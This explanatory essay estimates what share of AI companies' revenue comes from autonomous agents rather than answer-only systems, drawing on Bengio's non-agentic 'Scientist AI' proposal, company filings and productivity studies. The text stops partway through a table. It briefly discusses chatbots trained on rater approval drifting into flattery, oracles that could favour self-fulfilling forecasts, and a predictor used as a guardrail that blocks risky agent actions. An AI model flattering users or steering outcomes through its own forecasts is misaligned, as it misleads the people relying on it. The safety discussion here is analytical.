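# Commercial demand for autonomous AI agents and for AI that only answers questions

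## Predictors, answer-giving assistants and agents

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell it in two broad forms. Chatbots and AI search products answer questions and leave the user to act on the reply. With AI agents, a customer sets a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the software works through the steps with little human help. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from causing serious harm, consider very capable agents too dangerous to build. They propose powerful systems that only explain the world and estimate probabilities. If AI companies sold only explanations and probabilities, how much of today's agent revenue could they earn?

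### One request, three systems

Take a distributor of kitchen appliances that wants fewer late deliveries. (The figures for this firm, here and below, are invented.)

A non-agentic predictor outputs explanations and probabilities, has no goals of its own and takes no actions. For example, a firm could describe a shipment and its options, and the predictor would return a probability of delay for each, such as 30% if nothing changes, 20% with a different carrier and 15% through a different port. It could also explain the causes behind those probabilities. The logistics manager would still have to decide whether the lower risk justifies the extra freight cost, and then make the booking.

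An answer-giving assistant is a chatbot or search product that answers questions and leaves the user to act. Given the same problem, it might suggest the other port, list the customers to warn and write the email to the freight company. The manager still has to send the email and handle any reply.

An agent receives a goal and carries out a series of actions towards it with little human involvement. An agent asked to rebook a shipment, for example, looks up sailings, cancels the old booking, pays for the new one and updates the warehouse. If the new ship is delayed by a day, it rebooks. The agent's autonomy is how much of this happens without a person approving or doing it. The firm can adjust that, and could let the agent spend up to $500 on its own but require a signature above that.

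A model's output saves a firm nothing until a decision is made and carried out. With a predictor, the customer does both. An assistant helps the customer decide, and an agent does most of the deciding and acting. Real products don't fit these categories neatly, since an assistant that searches the web before replying has already taken a few steps unsupervised.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The most developed plan for a powerful predictor comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the design, which they call "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that dangerous agency depends on intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A chess program has a goal because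 it prefers winning to losing, but a model that only estimates how people's sentences tend to continue has none unless further training or the surrounding software supplies one. The design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and aims to leave out goals.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what. An inference machine then takes a question and a candidate answer and reports how probable the answer is. Each theory carries a weight, proportional to how plausible it was beforehand (shorter theories start ahead) multiplied by how well it accounts for the data. The inference machine averages over the theories:

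P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories fit the distributor's records: that congestion at the port causes the delays, with a weight of 0.6, and that the carrier does, with a weight of 0.4. Moving to another port would leave a 5% risk of delay if congestion is the cause and 30% if the carrier is, so the reported risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. Changing carrier reverses the two risks and gives 20%. In practice there are too many theories to calculate the sum exactly, so a neural network approximates it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve as computing power grows.

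The same system can propose experiments. A useful experiment is likely to distinguish between the competing theories. In this example, the firm could send a few containers through the usual port with a different carrier. People run the experiment and give the system the result. The 2025 paper proposes using such a system to speed up research in this way. It also proposes using one as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A third proposed use is to help work out whether anyone can build safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

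The paper says that a focus on non-agentic AI "may enable the benefits of AI innovation while avoiding the risks". Elsewhere it says "many of the benefits", and it singles out healthcare. *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, an article on the news site BetaKit, reported a similar argument from a conference speech, that AI without intentions of its own could still help with medical and climate problems, and that developers should put safety and beneficial science ahead of replacing jobs.

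That claim is about what society would gain, not what a seller would earn. Bengio (2025) acknowledged in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that there is a "huge commercial incentive" to build agents, because replacing some of the jobs people do requires long-range planning and agency. A predictor could therefore provide all the scientific benefits expected from the proposal and still earn only a small part of what agents earn.

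*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the design, which requires training to be "consequence-invariant". Training may use a fixed body of data and prior assumptions, but the effects that the model's answers have once people receive them must not influence training or determine which later versions are kept. Read strictly, this condition forbids the common software practice of trying two versions of a product on customers and keeping the one they come back to. A predictor's maker could still improve accuracy against the fixed data, and could presumably redesign the screen on which the answer appears, but could not let sales shape the predictor itself.

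The 2026 design also separates what people say from what is true. If a carrier claims that 98% of its ships arrive on time, the data records this as something the carrier said, and the system has to infer how punctual the ships really are. This is attractive to buyers because a lot of commercial information comes from people with something to sell. However, the deployed system withholds its prediction when the estimated harm of answering passes a threshold, so some paying customers would get no answer.

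Nobody sells a Scientist AI yet, so there are no sales figures for one. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build it, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In an interview recorded in April 2026 with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio agreed that agents are "what the world is demanding and building" and said that the next step after the guardrail is an agent built from the same predictor. According to the interview summary, LawZero has about $35 million in philanthropic funding, while a frontier model costs billions. Private capital supplies the vast majority of AI investment, as Bengio and colleagues note, so whether a predictor can cover its costs affects whether anyone builds a large one.

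### Older tools and oracles

The distinction between AI that answers questions and AI that acts is older than today's chatbots. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about dangerous AI had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions in a 2012 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) also used the term, and distinguished oracles from systems that carry out commands. The essayist Gwern Branwen later replied that economic competition would favour agents over tools.

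Safety researchers had a different worry about oracles: their answers also change the world. If a forecaster tells every importer that a port will be congested, importers go elsewhere and the port stays clear. A system rewarded for accuracy might even favor self-fulfilling forecasts. One remedy Bengio and colleagues suggest is to ask for the probability of an event assuming nobody ever sees the answer. This is sensible for safety, but it could make the product worse. A port forecast that doesn't account for its readers' reactions becomes less accurate as more of them subscribe and act on it. The assumption doesn't reduce accuracy for a question such as how a protein folds, because the answer is the same no matter who reads it.

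The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, makes a case similar to Bengio's. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes a speech in which Tegmark said that "we can create an amazingly inspiring future with tool AI" as long as nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any task at least as well as people. In his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he also argues that AGI would for now add little value beyond what tool AI can deliver.

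But Tegmark's "tool" covers much more than Bengio's predictor. The essay defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, and its examples include self-driving cars, which steer and brake without asking anyone. An agent that only rebooked the distributor's freight, under limits the firm could enforce, would also count as a tool. Much of today's agent revenue might therefore survive a rule that allowed only Tegmark's tools. Evidence that most benefits would survive such a rule does not establish the stronger claim that they would survive a rule allowing only predictors.

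### Why chatbot revenue is a rough stand-in

No true predictor is on the market, so what customers pay for answers from today's chatbots is the most obvious evidence of demand for one. This evidence is flawed because developers train those chatbots to please people, which Bengio's group counts as a source of agency.

Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. They then adjust it by trial and error, partly by rewarding replies that human raters approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes pleasing raters as a vague, informal goal. Flattery is a familiar result, because text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. In the 2025 talk, Bengio compared such training to coaching an actor, who can imitate people or please them. Scientist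 AI would be closer to a psychologist trying to explain why people say what they say. Bengio and colleagues list optimizing for user approval among the sources of agency that their design has to remove.

By this standard, a chatbot that takes no action outside the conversation still does not qualify as a non-agentic predictor. Like a predictor, it leaves any action to the customer, but its makers trained it differently. Part of its revenue also comes from services such as help with cover letters, encouragement and company, which a predictor would offer in a much plainer form or not at all.

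Revenue from answer-giving assistants can also understate demand for predictors. An insurer or a hospital that distrusts a flattering chatbot might pay more for a system with calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Few such buyers appear in chatbot sales figures. For consumer subscriptions, though, answer revenue is more likely to overstate demand for predictors, so it makes more sense as a high estimate than as a minimum.

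### From value to revenue

Knowing everything predictors are good for would not be enough to work out what their sellers could earn, because a seller receives only part of a product's benefit as revenue. That part is called value captured, and the full benefit to everyone is called value created.

The distributor shows how far a forecast's value can exceed its price. If a late delivery costs the firm $400 and the alternative port adds $30 in freight, cutting the risk of delay from 30% to 15% saves $60 on average, or $30 per shipment after freight. If a clerk's time for the rebooking costs $8, the firm gains $22. An agent that made the same forecast and also did the rebooking would save the $8. The forecast accounts for most of the benefit, yet its seller may collect very little of it. If several companies offer equally good forecasts, competition pushes the price towards the cost of producing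 one, perhaps a few cents. Competition between agents also lowers prices, but an agent's seller can at least point to a wage the firm no longer pays.

AI companies also charge in ways that only loosely track the value customers get. Many consumers pay a fixed monthly subscription. Businesses often buy API access, which lets their own software send queries to a model, and pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word or part of one. Income from these per-token charges is called usage-based revenue. An agent calls the model again after every step, so it uses far more tokens than a single answer does. At $10 per million tokens, a 3,000-token forecast brings in three cents, while an agent that makes forty calls of 5,000 tokens each brings in $2, whether or not the delivery arrives on time. Billing records also don't show how the customer used a reply, since the same reply might go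 to a manager's screen or straight into a booking system.

Young AI companies often report run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $100 million in December has a run-rate of $1.2 billion. If its monthly revenue rose evenly from $45 million in January, its actual sales for the year would be $870 million. Comparing a fast-growing agent business's run-rate with a forecasting company's annual sales would exaggerate the gap between them.

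## How AI revenue divides between answers and actions

Neither Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes how much it earns from answers and how much from actions. Anthropic breaks down its revenue by how it charges, and OpenAI splits its revenue between consumers and businesses. Any division between answers and actions is therefore an estimate. How customers pay is a useful first clue, because some kinds of pricing suit answers much better than agents.

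### Four ways to charge

OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT Plus subscription in 2023 at $20 a month, and its 2026 results imply that paying users now pay an average of $16 to $18 a month. A fixed price works for answers because people can only type and read so fast, which keeps the seller's costs predictable. An agent can run all night, and one customer can start several, so sellers cap how much use a subscription covers. Anthropic has warned investors that changing its caps could harm its reputation, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the company's stock market filing by GeekPark (极客公园). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects subscriptions to disappear because agents take more steps and use more tokens on each task.

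Usage-based prices vary by model. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, in September 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens that customers sent to Claude Fable 5.1 and $50 per million tokens that the model wrote. For Claude Sonnet 5, it charged $2 and $10, respectively. When a model rereads text it has recently processed, Anthropic can reuse stored results. For Fable 5.1, it charged $0.25 per million tokens reread this way.

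That discount matters a lot for agents. Suppose the appliance distributor pays 3.5 cents to send Fable a 1,000-token question about a late shipment and get a 500-token reply. An agent that rebooks the shipment might make forty calls, each time rereading 20,000 tokens of instructions and earlier steps and writing 500 new ones. At full price this would cost $9. If 90% of the tokens it reads come from storage, the cost falls to about $2, not counting any charge for storing the text. The agent then uses almost 550 times as many tokens as the question but brings in only 57 times as much revenue.

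Charging by the token suits agents because revenue rises with the amount of work they do. But the customer also pays for wasted steps, and Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already pulled back because of the cost. Developers can also sell answers by the token, but each answer brings in pennies.

Advertising pays for answers that users get for free. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (Sun [孙], 2026) reports that by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 90 cents a year for each of roughly 1.1 billion free users. Advertising suits answers because ads need someone looking at the screen. An agent that makes forty calls to rebook a shipment has no one to show an ad to until it reports back, although the company selling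 the agent could still earn a commission from the freight company that the agent picks.

A seller can also charge per result. Intercom, which makes customer service software, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved case. If Fin handled 1,000 inquiries and resolved 600, the client would pay $594. Intercom would receive nothing for the other 400 but would still pay to run the model on them. Per-result pricing suits actions with a clear end and moves the risk of failure from the buyer to the seller.

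Charging per result can also work for answers. Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the reply helped or leaves without asking for more, and a correct answer is often enough for that. The maker of a predictor could in principle charge per result too, if buyer and seller could agree on what counts as one.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before first selling shares to the public. GeekPark took the following split from the notes to the accounts.

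| Anthropic's revenue | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage-based | $3.80 billion (83%) | $13.06 billion (80%) |
| Subscriptions | $0.79 billion (17%) | $3.22 billion (20%) |

The two rows probably don't separate payment for actions from payment for answers. If the first row were payment for actions and the second payment for answers, the agent share of Anthropic's revenue would have fallen slightly in the same period that use of its agents grew rapidly, which is hard to believe.

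Both rows mix revenue from answers with revenue from actions. The usage-based row includes some API customers' software that only answers questions, such as a retailer's chatbot that explains the returns policy. The subscription row covers the personal plans, Pro and Max, and the Team and Enterprise plans for organizations. These plans give access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which plans, writes and tests changes to a program and fixes what breaks. A programmer who pays for Max and uses Claude Code to fix bugs therefore counts as a subscriber, just like someone who asks Claude for recipes.

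Revenue from answers is getting harder to separate from revenue from actions. Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files and operates other applications. In September 2026 the company began merging it with Claude.ai, its chat product (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Users can now start with a question and hand over a long task in the same conversation, so even Anthropic may find it difficult to divide a monthly fee between answers and actions.

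The size of the largest bills gives a better hint. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in over $10 million. At 3.5 cents per answer, a customer would need about 286 million answers to spend $10 million. A very busy customer service bot could produce that many, but an office full of people typing questions could not. Most of the money from these customers must therefore come from software that calls Claude automatically. This revenue does not necessarily all come from agents, since a program that sorts a million emails into folders also runs automatically but does not pursue a goal over many steps.

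According to Anthropic, Enterprise plan users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan cost about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500.

This comparison is between the top 5% of Claude Code users and the average user without Claude Code, so it does not show that a typical Claude Code user spends 20 times as much as a colleague who only chats. If the top 5% spend an average of $1,500 (20 times $75), they alone add $75 to the average across all Claude Code users. The average Claude Code user must therefore spend at least about as much as the average user without it, even if the other 95% spend nothing. If the other 95% spent $150 each, the average across all Claude Code users would be about $218, nearly three times as much. The groups may also differ in other ways. Some people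 without Claude Code use Cowork, and companies may accept bigger software bills for programmers than for the sales team.

Still, $1,500 a month is a price that no mass-market chat subscription comes close to. It shows how much some companies will pay for a person whose work consists largely of directing agents. (Whether they get their money's worth is a separate question.)

Part of the commercial value of answers doesn't appear in revenue. Anthropic records the cost of running Claude for free users under sales and marketing, along with advertising and the fees it pays to partners. According to GeekPark, the company describes a pattern in which programmers and other professionals first use Claude themselves, then persuade their employers to buy it. Free answers help Anthropic sell agents, so it has more to gain from giving them away than a company that sold only answers would.

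### OpenAI's consumers and businesses

OpenAI is not yet listed, so its figures come from executives and from people who heard them on an investor call in November 2026. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Consumers and businesses each supplied about half.

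On the consumer side, Sun reports nearly 100 million paying users, about 22 million more than a quarter earlier. OpenAI also gained 200 million free users over the same three months, and in October it reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. If consumers supplied $5 billion that quarter, including about $250 million from ads, subscriptions brought in roughly $4.75 billion. That is about $16 a month per subscriber based on 100 million subscribers, or $18 based on the roughly 89 million who were paying halfway through the quarter.

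ChatGPT, which mostly answers questions, earns about $20 billion a year from individuals, far more than Anthropic collects from all its subscribers. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to sell answers, but more than nine in ten weekly users pay nothing, and advertisers pay less than a dollar a year to reach each of them. ChatGPT subscribers also get some use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so even the consumer half of revenue doesn't come purely from answers.

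Businesses supplied about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase in OpenAI's revenue from the second quarter to the third. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, said that business revenue doubled over that period while consumer revenue rose 20%. Since each reached $5 billion in the third quarter, businesses paid about $2.5 billion in the second quarter and consumers about $4.2 billion, which matches OpenAI's total of $6.7 billion. Yang (杨, 2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, quotes Friar crediting the growth to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, a platform for agents that companies use as virtual assistants.

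Friar's explanation points towards agents, but not all business revenue comes from them. Companies also buy ordinary ChatGPT accounts for their staff. Sun notes that demand for image models also contributed to API sales, and a generated image counts as neither advice nor an action here.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to add together because the companies account for some sales differently. Both sell some of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, as Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI could report $80 in revenue.

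The difference matters because Anthropic relies heavily on cloud providers, which handled about 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Deducting partner fees would have reduced revenue by less than 23% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic includes those fees in its sales and marketing costs, which came to $3.81 billion, or 23% of revenue, and also covered advertising, staff and free users.

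Run-rates also cause confusion because estimates differ. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates Anthropic's at $80 billion at the end of October, while multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion.

### From chat subscriptions to coding agents

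In 2024, most AI revenue came from chat. That September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue for the year, with $2.7 billion (73%) coming from ChatGPT, which had about 10 million paying users. At the time, ChatGPT could write a program but couldn't spend hours testing and fixing it. OpenAI expected the other $1 billion to come from businesses that used its technology in other ways, many of them to build their own chatbots.

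Claude Code is the clearest case of an agent becoming a large business. Anthropic released an early version in February 2025 and opened it to the general public in May. Its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that this figure had more than doubled since the start of the year, to over $2.5 billion (quoted in Simon Willison, 2026).

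Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion. Three months at a $2.5 billion run-rate come to $0.63 billion, or 13% of that. This is a low estimate of agents' share of Anthropic's revenue, because it leaves out other companies' coding tools that run on Claude and agents for other kinds of work. It is also out of date, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than tripled, to $16.96 billion, by the third quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the growth earlier in the year largely to businesses' demand for coding.

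There is less evidence on competing products. Codex had 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to the online post *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, but user counts are a poor guide to revenue when many users have access through a general ChatGPT subscription. The same post puts annual revenue at over $3 billion for Cursor, a program in which people write code with AI. Some Cursor customers occasionally accept a suggested line, which is closer to an answer, while others have it write a whole feature.

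Adding Cursor's $3 billion in revenue to that of the model developers would also count some money twice, because Cursor passes on part of what its customers pay when it uses a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The $3 billion is still good evidence that people will pay for help with coding.

Coding may be an unusually good market for agents. Tests let an agent find many of its own mistakes and let the person in charge check the result without repeating the work. If the agent breaks something, the programmer can usually restore the previous version. Mistakes in rebooking freight are harder to undo, since the shipping company may not refund a cancelled booking. Growth in revenue from coding agents is therefore weak evidence that agents will earn as much in other fields.

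### Market totals and token counts

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures gives the most complete breakdown of business spending in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. It puts business spending on the use of AI at $177 billion as of September 2026, up from $33 billion a year before and $8.5 billion in 2024. An estimated $77.3 billion of that goes to applications, including $34.0 billion for coding and $25.0 billion for chatbots. Spending on coding agents sold by the AI developers themselves grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

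Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in high estimates because it has invested in Anthropic, which gains if investors believe this market is huge. The total also looks more like an annualized rate than a year's actual sales. Menlo assigns 69% of it, or $122 billion, to the leading developers, but Anthropic and OpenAI together took in only about $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including all of OpenAI's consumer revenue. Google's sales are unlikely to make up the difference.

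Menlo's figures don't cleanly separate spending on answers from spending on actions. Counting coding as actions and chatbots as answers would give actions 58% of the two categories combined, but Menlo describes both as places where agents work well, and says this is why spending is concentrated there. A company's chatbot subscription may now pay for an agent that prepares the monthly sales report. The estimate also leaves out consumers, who pay for a large share of the world's chatbot answers.

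OpenRouter, in which Menlo has also invested, gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. Menlo reports that agents account for 80% of the tokens that pass through it, about seven times as many as people typing their own requests. Agent traffic tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and overtook human traffic in early February 2026. Agent traffic has since grown 37-fold and human traffic fivefold.

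This is good evidence that developers now use models mainly to run agents, but it doesn't show that agents bring in 80% of the money. An agent rereads the same material many times, as in the distributor's rebooking, and sellers may charge very little for text they have already processed. Developers can also give routine steps to cheaper models. Shares of usage and spending can differ widely. In Menlo's figures, open-source models, which anyone can download and run, handle 19% of usage but receive 4% of spending, so customers spend less than a fifth as much on them per unit of usage as on other models.

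If agents use 80% of tokens, and those tokens cost on average a quarter as much as other tokens, agents account for (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1), or 50%, of spending. The quarter is assumed, and the actual ratio on OpenRouter could be higher or lower, but whenever agents' tokens have a lower average price, agents' share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens.

OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative of the wider market. They are mostly developers connecting software to models, a use where one would expect to find agents. The 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT don't send their questions through OpenRouter, and the $5 billion they pay each quarter doesn't depend on how many tokens they use.

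### A low and a high estimate

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 ($16.96 billion plus $10 billion). The share counted as agent revenue depends mostly on how one classifies API use and business accounts.

A low estimate counts only the coding agents that AI developers sell under their own names. Menlo's $24 billion a year is $6 billion a quarter, which gives:

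$6 billion / $27 billion = 22%

This share leaves out every agent that customers have built for themselves and every agent that does something other than coding. It still isn't a strict minimum, because Menlo's figure may include other developers' products and people also use coding agents to ask simple questions about a program. If Menlo's estimate were double the true figure, the share would be 11%.

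A high estimate treats all of Anthropic's usage-based revenue and all of OpenAI's business revenue as payment for agents. Anthropic's split for the first half of the year puts usage at 80%. Assuming the same proportion for the third quarter:

(0.80 × $16.96 billion + $5 billion) / $27 billion = 69%

The high estimate of 69% is probably too high because it includes revenue from many products that answer questions, from shop chatbots to ordinary ChatGPT accounts at work. But it leaves out the agents that people use through personal subscriptions. Counting all of Anthropic's subscriptions as well would raise the share to 81%, but that assumes nobody pays Anthropic for answers. The difference in accounting matters less, since deducting the largest possible partner fees from Anthropic's usage-based revenue lowers the high estimate from 69% to 64%.

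The OpenRouter figures can help narrow the range, assuming they roughly describe API and business use in general. The high estimate includes $18.6 billion of revenue from such use. If agents account for 80% of that revenue, they account for 55% of the two companies' total. If agent use brings in a quarter as much per token as other use, agents account for half of the $18.6 billion and 34% of the total. The agents' share therefore seems more likely to be between a third and a little over half than at either extreme.

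AI uses other than agents bring in $8 billion to $21 billion a quarter, depending on the estimate. Most of that revenue comes from answering questions, but it also includes images, routine text processing and chatbot companionship.

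## The human work that remains after advice

Customers who buy an answer still have to act on it, and sellers of agents charge for taking over that work. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that buyers never wanted the answer for its own sake. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice on which stock to buy. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, but even someone who asks it for a route would rather arrive "without doing any driving".

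Competition adds to the pressure to remove people from decisions. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If human supervision accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed, while a rival without the supervisor has no such limit. Gwern also claims that acting makes an AI better at prediction, which would increase the rival's advantage.

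Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents. But the pressure to adopt them remains, and Gwern predicts that buyers will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools.

### Ten hours of work

The trading example is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

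speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a task takes ten hours, three for deciding what to do and seven for doing it. Even perfect, free and instant advice would remove only the three hours of deciding, and the seven hours of doing the task would remain. In this case f is 0.3 and s is infinite, so the speed-up is 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

If an agent does nine hours' worth of the work in 0.9 hours and a person needs one hour to review it, the task takes 1.9 hours, a 5.3-fold speed-up.

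This advantage depends on how long the review takes. If the review takes 6.1 hours, the total is seven hours and the agent is no faster than perfect advice. The agent may still save a little labor, because the reviewer can do something else during the 0.9 hours it runs.

The agent will also fail sometimes. Suppose the reviewer always notices the failure, throws the work away and spends seven hours doing the job with the free advice. If the agent fails with probability p, the average task takes 1.9 + 7p hours, which is less than seven as long as p is below 73%. An agent that fails more than half the time could therefore still save more time than perfect advice, but only if an hour of review catches every failure.

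Amdahl's law measures only time, so it leaves out the value of better decisions, which can matter more than the hours saved. For the appliance distributor, a good forecast was worth $30 per shipment, while handing over the rebooking saved only another $8.

### What people do with advice

Real advice is imperfect, and people have to choose which parts of it to follow. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave a random selection of the owners access to an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and measured the effect of its advice on revenues and profits.

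The researchers detected no average effect. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while the strongest may have gained more than 15%. The two groups did not seem to ask different questions or get different advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to implement.

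The model used in the trial is old, and a newer one might give struggling owners fewer harmful suggestions. The trial is also stronger evidence that it is hard to choose among suggestions than that it is hard to carry them out. An agent that carried out the suggestions would also have needed to choose well among them.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 people in the UK made medical decisions with and without a chatbot. Participants read about everyday medical situations, named possible conditions and chose what to do, such as calling a family doctor or going to an urgent clinic. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used any other source, such as an internet search. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, chatbot users identified relevant conditions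 in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the control group.

The trial appeared in February 2026, but 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) lists the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risks to inaccurate and inconsistent answers, which newer models and calibrated probabilities could both reduce. More accurate probabilities alone would not be enough, though, because even highly accurate systems can lead to poor decisions if their answers are confusing or too general (CancerConnect, *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?*).

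Both trials compared people who had AI advice with people who did not. A company choosing between advice and automation also needs to know how a person with AI compares with the AI alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual results vary). People with AI did 0.64 better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

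Whether combining a person with an AI helped depended on which was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) adds that the losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. In one example, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

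Most of those experiments used older software that sorted cases into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the exercise with newer studies. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did 0.53 better on average than people without it. Only 171 results also included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The results vary so much between experiments that neither average is much use for predicting what will happen in a particular job.

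A customer who has to keep a person in charge can therefore expect to gain from advice. But if the AI already decides better than the person, the customer may gain more by removing the person. Gwern describes this in "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. Human partners at first added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

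But removing the person does not always require an agent. In many of the older experiments, the AI working without a person only classified things, and a simple program could have acted on the result.

### From suggestions to agents

Programmers have used both suggestions and agents, so software offers the most direct comparison. The early tools, which predate coding agents, only proposed the next piece of code as the programmer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomized experiments on such a tool, covering 4,867 developers. Those who had the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

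Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who compared 24 organizations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. Cursor added an agent in November 2024. Once the agent became the default way to generate code, the 24 organizations with access merged 39% more changes into their programs each week. The share of changes they later undid did not rise significantly over the next six months.

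Eight organizations make a small comparison group, and a merged change can be worth a great deal or almost nothing. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, as saying that no single measure yet captures AI's economic effect on software engineering.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found a less consistent benefit in open-source projects. Agents sped up work greatly only in projects that showed no sign of earlier AI use. In projects whose developers already had an AI assistant in their editor, the gain was small or soon faded. For these developers, good suggestions may already have provided much of the benefit.

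The largest comparison covers more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then followed the work through several stages. Developers bundle lines of code into commits, which are saved sets of changes. They submit commits in a pull request for colleagues to review and merge, and eventually publish a new version of the program, called a release.

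The table shows the changes that Demirer and colleagues measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A programmer watches a supervised agent as it works, while an autonomous agent takes a whole task and reports back. The last column counts only what the autonomous agents produced.

| Output | Suggestions | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
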